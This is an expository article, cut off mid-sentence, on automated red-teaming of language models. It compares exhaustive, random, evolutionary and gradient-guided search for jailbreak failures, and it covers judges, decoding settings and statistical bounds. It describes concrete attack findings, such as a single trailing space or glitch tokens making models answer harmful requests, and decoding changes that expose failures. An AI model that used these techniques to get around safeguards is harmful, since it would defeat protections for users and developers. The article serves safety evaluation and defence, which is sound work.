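# Exhaustive, Random, Evolutionary and Gradient-Guided Search for Language Model Failures under Fixed Budgets

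## What is being searched, and what does a budget buy?

Automated red-teaming uses software to look for inputs that make a language model break its rules. The name comes from military exercises and computer security, where a red team plays the attacker against its own side. Developers red-team a model before releasing it, and outside auditors do so to check the developers. People also do this by hand, but a program can send thousands of inputs an hour and record every result. Because no program can try every possible input, every automated search has a limited budget of queries, computation or money, and anyone reading its result needs to know how it used that budget.

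Researchers have proposed many ways to spend a search budget. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026), a paper on organizing red-teaming agents, lists gradient optimization, genetic search, template mutation, iterative refinement and branching search. Most of the field builds on four basic methods: exhaustive testing of a small set, random sampling, evolutionary search and gradient-guided token search.

### Prompts, judges and failures

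A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at roughly 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. The prompt is the whole sequence of tokens the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions, the chat formatting and the user's request. A suffix is a short string of tokens that a search adds to the end of the request, changing only those tokens as it runs. One query is one input sent to the target model and the output it returns.

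A failure is an output that breaks a stated rule, as decided by a stated judge. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier, a second language model or a simple text match, and the choice of judge sometimes matters more than the search does. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance*, Zhang, Jing and Wan (2024) scored attacks on two open models both by checking the output for set phrases and by having GPT-3.5-turbo rate whether it was harmful. Against LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, their own algorithm succeeded on 100% of requests by the phrase match and 42% by GPT-3.5-turbo's ratings. For one of the older algorithms, run against Vicuna-7B, the two figures were 99.8% and 1.5%. The target models sometimes produced text unrelated to the request, which the phrase match counted as a success. A model judge makes mistakes too. Ehghaghi and colleagues list false positives, false negatives and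 bias between categories of harm among the limits of their model judge.

Whether a prompt "fails" also depends on decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Deterministic or "greedy" decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. One query is enough to show whether a prompt fails under greedy decoding, but under sampling each prompt has its own probability of failure. If that probability is 1%, a tester who sends the prompt once has a 99% chance of seeing no failure.

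Testers often cannot get deterministic outputs. Hosted models still return varying answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, which is supposed to give greedy decoding. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is server load, which changes how many requests are processed together in a batch. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and different orders give different rounding errors. Testers cannot set the temperature at all on the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists it as unsupported, and Anthropic tells developers to omit it for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone testing these models from outside has to treat each prompt as having a probability of failure, and one output without a failure as a single sample.

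### What the tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A black-box tester can only send inputs and see outputs, so two prompts that both get a flat refusal look the same, even if one came close to working.

Grey-box access adds some view of the model's inner workings, and for search the useful part is the token probabilities. They let a tester score near misses with the token-forcing loss. The tester picks a target output $t_1, \ldots, t_T$ and computes how improbable the model finds it, given a suffix $x$:

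$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt with } x,\ t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

If the model gives each of three target tokens a probability of one half, the loss is $3 \ln 2$, or about 2.1. If it gives all three a probability of one, the loss is zero. A search can therefore select the suffix with the lower loss long before any output breaks a rule. But the loss is only a proxy for failure. In jailbreak tests, the target is commonly an agreeable opening phrase, which a model can produce without going on to write anything harmful.

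White-box access means access to the model's full weights, which lets a search compute gradients. A single gradient computation estimates how the loss would change if any one token in the suffix were replaced with any other token in the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues explain that this estimate is a first-order approximation. It is most reliable for small changes, and swapping one token for another is not a small change, so a search still has to test the promising swaps on the model itself.

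Testers' access to a model often determines which search method they use, before they consider efficiency. According to the OpenAI guide, GPT-6.2 also doesn't provide log-probabilities, so outside testers have only its outputs. One workaround is to optimize an input on an open model and then send it to the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with a small Qwen2.5 model as the stand-in and the larger Qwen3-8B as the target. The transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps, and the success rate levelled off early. A developer with the weights can run the gradient search directly on the target model, so an outside audit and an in-house test of the same model may use very different searches.

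### The size of the space

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^L$ suffixes of length $L$. For $V = 128{,}000$ the numbers run as follows.

| Suffix length | Number of suffixes | Share covered by a million queries | Time to test all at a million queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | all | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 tokens | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.006% | 4.6 hours |
| 3 tokens | $2.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.00000005% | 66 years |
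| 20 tokens | about $10^{102}$ | effectively none | effectively forever |

Twenty tokens is an ordinary length for a suffix in this literature. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, conclude from the same exponential growth that nobody can enumerate the set. Suffixes are the smallest of the three sets they consider. If the extra tokens can be inserted as one block anywhere in the prompt, the count grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. If they can be scattered, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ ways to place 20 tokens among the 100 tokens of a prompt, for each of the $10^{102}$ possible suffixes. The table also allows only one query per suffix, which is too few when the model samples its outputs.

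The difficulty of finding a failure depends on how common failures are and how well the search is steered toward them, not on the size of the space. If one suffix in a thousand works, a thousand random tries have about a 63% chance of hitting at least one, whether the space holds ten billion suffixes or $10^{102}$. The size of the space does, however, rule out any claim to have checked all of it.

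A tester can shrink the space by searching over something coarser than tokens. *AutoPI* (2026) does this for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Its catalogue lists 132 sub-techniques, which give 132 single tests, 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples. All of these would fit into a million queries, but there are more than six billion sets of six. Each sub-technique can also be worded in many ways, and a sweep tries only one or a few of them.

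### Four ways to search it

Bounded enumeration fixes a finite set of inputs or settings in advance and tests every member. Under deterministic decoding, a finished enumeration shows which members cause failures, as far as the judge can be trusted. Everything outside the set remains untested.

Independent random sampling draws each test from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier results. It can waste many queries because it doesn't use near misses to choose later tests. But ordinary statistical methods apply to the draws, including an upper confidence bound on the failure rate when no failure is found.

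Evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs, scores them, retains the better ones, and produces new ones by mutation (changing one input) and recombination (joining parts of two). In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, the population is a leaderboard of injections scored by attack success rate. A language model diagnoses what worked, then revises and combines entries to produce new ones.

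Gradient-guided token search uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements in a suffix, tests a batch from the shortlist on the model, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. This requires white-box access. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which dates from 2023, and dozens of later methods build on it.

In this literature, the word "random" covers both independent sampling and random local search, which makes a random change to the best input so far and keeps the result only if the score improves. Best-of-N, a well-known attack, has been implemented both ways. The original version draws independent random alterations of a request and picks the most successful. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, adapted it as one of 33 baselines taken from existing attacks. The adapted version is still called best-of-N, but it uses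 hill-climbing, perturbing the current best suffix at each step and keeping the change only if the token-forcing loss falls. It ranked near the bottom at forcing models to emit random tokens. That result has little bearing on best-of-N as first published, and *Claudini* warns against reading its low rankings as proof that a method is weak.

The distinction matters most when a search finds no failures. A thousand independent draws count as a thousand trials, but a thousand steps of local search count as only one, because each step starts from where the last one ended. Evolutionary and gradient-guided search also build on earlier steps, so the unit to count for all three is the campaign, one complete run from a fresh start. Iterative refinement is also an adaptive method, because an attacker model rewrites the prompt after reading the target's last reply.

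### What the search is for

Someone who wants to know whether a safeguard can be broken at all needs only one failure, so the search can adapt freely, concentrate on whatever looks weak, and stop at the first success. Estimating how often failures occur requires sampling from a distribution fixed in advance, preferably one that resembles real use, and counting every result without steering the search toward failures. A developer who plans to repair the model needs failures that differ from one another. The hundredth variant of a known failure adds almost nothing, so the search has to use part of its budget to move away from what already works. *RedDarwin* (2026), which evolves reusable attack procedures, therefore records how many distinct procedures succeed within the query budget as well as how many requests they break.

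Published numbers tend not to separate these goals. Attack success rate at N is the share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts produces a failure. It mainly measures how well a search finds one failure per request, rather than how often the model fails. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that complies with a request on the first attempt with one that complies only on the tenth. Both score 100% at ten attempts. Similarly, if queries are sampled independently, a 1% chance of failure per query becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure in a hundred queries.

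Diversity is similarly ambiguous, since it can describe the candidates a search keeps or the failures it finds. Zhang and colleagues made their search keep dissimilar suffixes and added some randomness, and success on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat rose from 37.5% to 42.3%. They did this to stop the search from retracing its steps on the way to a single good suffix, and they did not count kinds of failure. The kinds a tester can find also depend on the method. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box techniques produce attacks in natural language, whereas gradient methods are the strongest at finding strings that look like gibberish to people. A tester who used only those black-box techniques would probably never find such strings.

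### What a budget buys

Testers state budgets in queries, tokens, floating-point operations (FLOPs), time or money. Queries are the easiest to count, but they leave out computation done outside the target model. *RedDarwin* allows every system at most ten calls to the target model per request, and notes that this does not equalize the computation of the helper models that write and refine the attacks. Token counts at least account for prompt length.

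FLOPs measure the compute used by the target, the attacker model, the judge and the gradient steps in a single unit. The usual approximation is $2NL$ FLOPs for running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens, plus about $4NL$ for computing gradients. Ehghaghi and colleagues favour FLOPs because they don't depend on hardware, but acknowledge that they leave out memory bandwidth and latency. FLOPs are of limited use to an outsider testing a closed model whose parameter count is secret. In practice, testers are limited by time and money, but how much of each a search takes depends on equipment and prices.

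The unit used to measure a budget can change which method looks best. On the open model Qwen3-4B, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared PAIR, an iterative refinement method, with random draws from eight fixed templates. After ten steps, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of the requests and the templates on 86%. But the templates used less computation to reach 50%, an average of 21 trillion FLOPs per request against 31 trillion for PAIR. A tester who counts steps and wants the most successes would therefore choose PAIR, while the templates would suit someone who needs only a 50% success rate and wants to minimize computation.

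Results can also depend on the size of the budget and how it is divided. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies on five optimization tasks with many combinations of fresh starts and iterations per start. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty. Their searches were for computer programs rather than model failures, so the same effect may not occur in red-teaming, but the finding is a reason to check for it. A budget also needs a rule for when to stop. The fullest strategy in *AutoPI* allows 529 attempts per scenario: one initial attempt, one for each of the 132 sub-techniques, and up to three variants of each that fails. A tester can stop at the first success to show that a scenario can be broken, but has to keep going to find out how many of the sub-techniques work.

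Suppose a search uses a million queries on twenty-token suffixes and the judge flags nothing. The model may have no such failures, or they may be too rare to turn up in a million tries. The search may also have stayed in one unpromising region, sampling may have happened to return the harmless output each time, or the judge may have missed a failure. Casper and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The assumptions depend on the method. Enumeration relies on having listed the right set, and random sampling relies on having drawn from the right distribution. An adaptive search needs some evidence that it would have found a failure if one existed. Finding no failure therefore reflects the search as well as the model, and the question for each of the four methods is how much of that result a tester can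 attribute to the model.

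## What can be tested exhaustively on a small budget?

A million queries are enough to test every token in a large vocabulary seven times, or every common punctuation mark on tens of thousands of requests. Bounded enumeration is feasible for sets this small, and a tester who checks every member can draw conclusions about the whole set.

### Small inputs in software testing

The idea comes from software engineering, where it is called bounded exhaustive testing. *Software assurance by bounded exhaustive testing* (Coppit, Yang and colleagues, 2005) defines it as automatically testing a program on all valid inputs up to a specified size. For instance, an engineer could run a sorting program on all 3,906 lists of up to five items drawn from five possible values.

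The computer scientist Daniel Jackson's small scope hypothesis is that any given fault is likely to show up on some small input. If so, testing all the small inputs should expose most faults. There are known exceptions. For example, if a program fails only when its 10,000-item buffer is full, no short input will reveal the fault.

Engineers can check the hypothesis on conventional programs by planting faults. They make many slightly wrong copies of a program, run each copy on all inputs up to a given size, and see how the share of copies they catch grows with the size. *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (Sullivan, Yang and colleagues, 2004) applied bounded exhaustive testing to Galileo, an existing tool for analysing how component failures combine into system failures, and named the generation of enough test inputs as a key problem. According to *Efficient Bounded Exhaustive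 Input Generation from Program APIs* (2023), brute-force generation from a program's own methods can run out of resources before it finishes, even at very small sizes. *Reducing the Costs of Bounded-Exhaustive Testing* (Jagannath, Lee and colleagues, 2009) also considers the work of inspecting the results, and groups failing tests so that people have fewer to read.

No one seems to have run a planted-fault experiment of this kind on a language model, and the hypothesis is less plausible for language models. An ordinary program often runs the same lines of code on a short list as on a long one. A language model applies essentially the same computation to every input, so a short prompt doesn't exercise a particular branch of code. The evidence on language models comes from separate enumerations, each of which shows what one small set contains.

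### One character at a time

Adding a single character is about the smallest change a tester can make to a prompt. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered its effect by accident when an error in another experiment left a space at the end of the input to the open model Vicuna-7B, and the model began to answer harmful requests. They then tested an added space with 100 harmful requests on eight open models with six to eight billion parameters. The space goes at the end of the formatted prompt, after the marker that opens the model's turn, so a tester must control the chat template as well as the request.

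With the space, Vicuna-7B's rate of harmful outputs rose from 3% to 100%, ChatGLM-6B's from 8% to 62% and Mistral-7B's from 21% to 58%. Llama 2 stayed at 0% and Llama 3 reached only 3%. Falcon-7B's rise from 73% to 84% means less, because it complied with most of the requests even without the space.

Lin and colleagues also tested the 32 characters in Python's standard punctuation list. Testing all of them and the space takes about 3,300 queries per model. Some characters matched or beat the space on particular models, but these results are weaker than they look because the judge counted any output without a refusal phrase as harmful. The researchers checked 80 outputs by hand and agreed with the judge on 74, but they also found that characters other than the space were more likely to produce gibberish that the judge counted as harmful.

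The researchers think the space prompts a model to begin a numbered list instead of refusing. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token. When the researchers tokenized 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. If they are right, other tokens that usually come before lists should work too, including ones outside the tested set.

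To find the best single token in Vicuna's vocabulary, Lin and colleagues used the gradient-guided method GCG with a suffix one token long. The search kept switching between tokens, so they tested the five it had chosen most often over 100 steps. Those five succeeded on 12% to 81% of requests, all lower rates than a space character achieved. Vicuna uses Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so testing every token would have taken 32,000 queries per request and identified the best one. When the vocabulary is this small, a tester who can run that many queries has little reason to rely on a gradient.

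These results give the small scope hypothesis mixed support. One character was enough to expose a serious weakness in several models. But the space had no effect on Llama-2-7B, while the longer suffixes that Zhang and colleagues found often worked against the chat version of that model, so passing the space test would have been weak evidence that the model was safe. In the version of the study published a year later, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report the same behaviour in Claude and GPT-3.5. The open models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how current models would perform.

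### Every token in the vocabulary

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that make a model behave oddly, often because the tokenizer learned them but they rarely appeared in the model's training data. In one example, a model describes a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, but answers correctly when the user writes "fort awesome". Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens can also get unsafe outputs past the safeguards of several model families, including commercial systems.

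In *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested the entire vocabulary of ten open models. Under greedy decoding, each model had to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. At three queries per token, a full scan took 96,000 queries for the smallest vocabulary and 786,432 for the largest. The share of the vocabulary flagged as glitch tokens ranged from 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) to 19.5% (Mistral-7B).

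The test simply compares each output with the right answer, but the number of flagged tokens still depends on the definition of failure. Between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens failed only the letter-counting task. A tester who regards miscounting letters as an ordinary weakness of language models would exclude these tokens and report a smaller number.

A complete scan can serve as an answer key for testing faster methods. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports full scans of five models on a workstation with two A100 GPUs, which took between ten and almost sixty hours. The paper's own detector tests a random tenth of the vocabulary, trains a classifier on the model's internal activations, and then tests only the remaining tokens that the classifier flags. It took an hour and a half on average, against 27 hours for a full scan, and found 64% of the glitch tokens. GlitchHunter, an older tool that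 looks for clusters of similar tokens, took almost eight hours and found 27%. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced GlitchHunter, had reported 63% for it. So a detector's score depends heavily on the models and the answer key used to test it.

The same approach could be used to score a gradient-guided search. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao et al., 2026) uses gradients to pick tokens likely to make the model's next-token predictions uncertain. Across ten models, it found an average of 980 glitch tokens among its first 2,000 candidates. Magikarp, which looks for tokens with unusually small embedding vectors, found 886. GlitchMiner therefore found about a tenth more at this budget, but the figures do not show what share of all glitch tokens either method found.

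The missing total cannot be taken from another study's scan, because Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a token has to fail the repetition task with three different prompts. Their gradient search found 532 such tokens among its first 2,000 candidates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures in *GlitchProber* imply that about one token in five is a glitch token on that model under its looser definition, so 2,000 random tokens would include about 400. Comparing the two numbers understates the gradient search's advantage over random sampling, because fewer random tokens would meet the stricter definition. A full scan under that definition would take 96,000 short queries and provide the missing total.

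### How much faster is enumeration than guessing?

Suppose that exactly one of $N$ inputs causes a failure, and that every test is reliable. A tester who works through the set in an order unrelated to the failure's position is equally likely to meet it at any point from the first test to the last. The average number of tests is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2}.$$

A tester who samples with replacement, so that the same input can come up again, has a $1/N$ chance of success on every draw, and needs $N$ draws on average. Enumeration is therefore about twice as fast. With $K$ failing inputs the averages become $(N+1)/(K+1)$ and $N/K$, and the advantage soon disappears. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens:

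| Failing inputs | Average tests, enumeration in random order | Average tests, sampling with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| 10 | 11,636 | 12,800 |
| 100 | 1,267 | 1,280 |

Enumeration helps most when the tests find no failures. Testing each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary once then shows that none of them fails, whereas 128,000 random draws with replacement still have a 37% chance of missing a single failing token. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 589,000 draws, and drawing every token at least once takes about 1.6 million on average.

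The order of testing matters if the budget might run out early. Shuffling the list beforehand uses none of the testing budget, and a tester who then covers 60% of the list has a 60% chance of finding the failure if there is only one. This calculation doesn't work for a list in alphabetical or vocabulary order, because failures may cluster in the untested part.

### Erase-and-check

Checking a small number of cases can sometimes cover an enormous set. Kumar and colleagues do this with erase-and-check, a defence built around a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The simplest version runs the filter on the prompt as received, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these variants harmful.

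Suppose the filter correctly labels a harmful request $P$, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is $P$ itself, so the filter will examine $P$ and the method will reject the prompt. This holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. With $d = 20$, the filter's 21 checks cover all of the roughly $10^{102}$ suffixes of twenty tokens.

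The number of checks rises steeply when the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. Suppose up to 20 tokens of a 120-token prompt may be the attacker's. If they form one block at an unknown position, there are 2,210 shortened versions to check. If the attacker can scatter them, there are too many versions to check in full, and even a limit of three scattered tokens leaves 288,100. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens.

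The guarantee holds only for requests that the filter recognizes in their original form. On a standard set of harmful requests, a filter based on Llama 2 recognized 92%, and a smaller classifier, DistilBERT, recognized 100% after training on examples from the same collection, so these are also the guaranteed detection rates under attack. Neither filter protects against an attacker who rewords the request, because deleting tokens from a reworded prompt does not restore the original. The guarantee also covers only the label on the prompt, not what the target model would write in reply. Every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, but at $d = 20$ the method still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

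Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random selection of the shortened versions. With 30% of them, the method still caught more than 90% of prompts attacked with GCG, which implies that several versions of the same prompt usually trigger the filter. Checking a random selection is faster, but it removes the guarantee, since the selection may leave out the only version that triggers the filter.

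### The jailbreak oracle

A tester can also hold the prompt fixed and enumerate the model's possible replies. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) defines the jailbreak oracle problem as deciding, for a given model, prompt, decoding method and judge, whether there is a reply that the judge counts as a failure and that the model would produce with at least a certain probability. Under greedy decoding, one query gives the answer. Under sampling, the possible replies form a tree, and with ten candidate tokens at each step there are $10^{20}$ possible replies of 20 tokens.

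Long replies are always individually improbable, so the threshold has to fall with length. For a reply of $n$ tokens it is

$$\tau(n) = \epsilon \cdot L_n,$$

where $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a typical reply, estimated on harmless prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a number that the tester chooses. The main experiments use $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, so a reply counts if it is at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical one. The threshold also limits the size of the task. The probabilities of all $n$-token openings add up to at most one, so no more than $1/\tau(n)$ of them can reach the threshold. If a typical 20-token opening has a probability of one in a million, that limit is still ten billion.

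The program Boa first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is a failure, it explores the tree, starting with the branches whose partial replies look most promising to a judge model. Boa stops when it finds a failure, finishes the tree or runs out of time. Anyone can inspect a failure it finds. If it finishes the tree, the judge has found no failure among the replies above the threshold. If it runs out of time, the question remains open.

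On Llama 3.1 8B, with ten minutes per prompt on H100 GPUs, Boa timed out on 89 of 128 prompts, found failures for 31, and finished the tree without finding any for the other eight. On the 70-billion-parameter version it finished 58, partly because that model offered fewer plausible tokens at each step and gave shorter refusals. Boa is more impressive at finding failures than at guaranteeing their absence. On the 8B model, it found failures for 24.2% of the prompts, while ordinary sampling found them for only 11.7% when it processed the same number of tokens.

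A finished tree rules out any single harmful reply above the threshold, as far as the judge can recognize one, but it doesn't limit the total probability of failure. Lin, Suri and colleagues describe their setting as covering failures that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but their definition applies a threshold to each reply separately. In the example above, the threshold for a 20-token reply is $10^{-10}$. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and a billion wordings just below that threshold would together make up almost a tenth of the model's replies. As a shortcut, Boa also considers only the 512 most probable tokens at each step, which the researchers defend as sufficient for typical settings.

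### A grid of decoding settings

Decoding settings are also few enough to test exhaustively. Top-k sampling draws each token from the $k$ most probable ones, while top-p sampling draws from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Lin, Suri and colleagues ran Boa on Llama 3.1 8B with two values of $p$, three values of $k$ and two temperatures. These five sampling rules and two temperatures give at most ten combinations.

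At the default setting, Boa found failures for 24% of the prompts. With top-k sampling, it found them for more than 90% at every value of $k$ the researchers tried. For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found no failure at the default setting but found one once the settings changed. The researchers take this as support for the suggestion by Huang and colleagues (2024) that safety training fits a model's default settings too closely.

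Part of the gap exists because top-k always keeps $k$ tokens available, even when the model puts nearly all its probability on a refusal, and Boa is designed to find improbable replies. The 90% is the share of prompts for which Boa could reach a failure, and ordinary users would see failures far less often. Still, a tester who tried only the default would have missed most of these failures. Outside testers cannot run such a grid on the newest commercial models, which do not let them set the temperature. Temperature and $p$ are also continuous, so even a complete grid tests only some of their values.

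### What a complete sweep can miss

Inputs that pass a test individually can still fail in combination. *GlitchPatch* repairs each glitch token by replacing it with a sequence of other tokens that together spell the same string, and each of those tokens has passed all three tests by itself. On Qwen3.8-27B, using only the top-ranked sequence repaired 72% of the glitch tokens, and another 5% had no possible replacement. For most of the rest, a sequence made entirely of normal tokens failed the follow-up checks. A scan of single tokens is therefore weak evidence about pairs, and testing every pair in that vocabulary would take more than 60 billion queries per task.

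Testing every prompt in the set once can still miss failures, because sampled decoding allows many different replies to the same prompt. Lin, Suri and colleagues tested prompts that an automated attack called TAP had written for Qwen 3. Under greedy decoding, 13% of the prompts produced a failure, compared with 47% when they used Boa to search the replies available under sampling. A tester who sends each prompt once under greedy decoding would therefore record most of the vulnerable prompts as safe.

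Repeating each test makes intermittent failures easier to catch but takes many more queries. If an input fails on one query in ten, a tester needs 29 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Testing every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary this way takes 928,000 queries instead of 32,000, and would probably still miss an input that fails once in a thousand queries. When outputs are sampled, even testing every input therefore supports only a statistical claim about each one.

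Repeating the sweep does not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Lin, Suri and colleagues note that models often refuse at first and then comply later in the same reply. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would pass every such reply. The tester can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the passed outputs, and then correct the result for it.

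## What does random sampling show when it finds no failure?

Most sets of inputs are far too large to enumerate, so testers sample them at random. If the sample contains no failures, that doesn't rule failures out, but it puts a statistical upper bound on how common they are. The bound takes three lines to calculate, but the conditions it depends on are harder to meet.

### The zero-failure bound

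Suppose that every test has the same probability $p$ of producing a failure, and that the tests are independent. The probability that $n$ tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero failures in 520 tests gives a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%, or one in 701. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses these two sizes because AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the paper's eight test sets.

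The formula is the zero-event case of the exact confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The shortcut $3/n$, known as the rule of three, became well known through a medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They may not have been the first to use it, since *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, provided they had more than 30 patients. With ten tests, the shortcut gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

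A 95% bound of 0.57% means that if the failure rate were 0.57% or more, a run of 520 tests would find no failures at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%. Some software gives a higher figure for the same data, 0.71%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so with zero events its upper limit is really a 97.5% bound.

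A tester can also start with a worrying failure rate and calculate how many tests to run. If the true rate is 0.1%, a run of 520 tests has a 59% chance of finding no failure, and the tester needs 2,995 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests all pass | Chance that 2,100 tests all pass | Tests needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | effectively none | 299 |
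| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 299,572 |

Kaur concludes from figures like these that current test sets are large enough to detect failures that occur about once in a hundred tests, but much too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is good evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

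The bound is a worst case rather than a forecast. Multiplying 0.57% by a million conversations gives 5,700 failures, the most the data allow at 95% confidence, and the likely number may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious figures in later calculations can backfire, and recommends a Bayesian estimate based on what the analyst already knows. That estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions, called the prior. After 520 tests without a failure, two standard priors meant to represent ignorance give average failure rates of 0.19% and 0.10%. A tester with records from an earlier version of the model could use them to form a better prior than either.

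The failure count has to be exact and complete. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate published with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Without them, a published 0% may be rounded down from a result such as two failures in 520 tests, which has an upper bound of 1.2%. Discarding bad runs distorts the result more. At a true failure rate of 0.57%, one in twenty batches of 520 tests will show no failures by chance, so a tester who runs twenty batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one such batch to publish. A developer who repairs the model after a failure has a new model and needs to restart the count with fresh prompts.

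### The distribution behind the sample

The bound applies to the distribution the tester sampled from. For example, a model might never fail on requests in English but always fail on requests in Welsh.

| Language | Share of tests | Share of real use | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.9% | 10% | 0% |
| Welsh | 0.1% | 90% | 100% |
| Both together | | | 0.1% in tests, 90% in use |

A run of 520 tests has a 59% chance of containing no Welsh request. In that case every test passes, and the tester calculates an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. This bound is correct for the test distribution, where the failure rate is 0.1%, but users see failures nine times out of ten. Kaur argues more generally that failures can be confined to inputs that are extremely rare in the tests and almost universal in deployment, so a run with no failures puts no limit on the deployed failure rate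 unless we assume some link between the two distributions.

Assuming a limit on how far the two distributions differ would link them. If no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the tests, then the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the failure rate in the tests. With $c = 5$, a bound of 0.57% becomes 2.9%. In the Welsh example, $c$ is 900, so the calculated bound is above 100%, which is too high to be useful. A tester needs data about real use to justify a value of $c$.

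Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. On a measure based on word frequencies, prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real queries. A second measure, based on a neural network's representation of each sentence, gave nearly the same figures. Harmful requests are likely to differ from everyday chat, and Kaur acknowledges that the test sets could still resemble what attackers send, but knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

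The same limit applies to inputs that a program generates. If a tester draws 520 twenty-token suffixes uniformly at random and none of them works, the upper bound on the share of working suffixes is 0.57%. There are about $10^{102}$ such suffixes, so almost $10^{100}$ of them could still work. The bound is useful for estimating the risk from someone who types random tokens, but an attacker needs only one working suffix and searches for it rather than drawing uniformly.

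A pooled bound can hide a weak category even when the overall distribution is right. If the 520 tests cover ten categories of harm equally, each category has only 52 tests, and the bound for any one category is 5.6%.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The derivation multiplies the pass probabilities, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Test sets rarely meet this condition, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template or rephrase one request several ways. If the model handles the first version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the later tests add less information. Singh (2026) similarly notes in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that an agent's correlated actions within an episode are not additional independent trials.

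Survey statisticians dealt with this problem long ago, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. Their correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by the variance that the same number of independent draws would have given. For clusters of $m$ items each,

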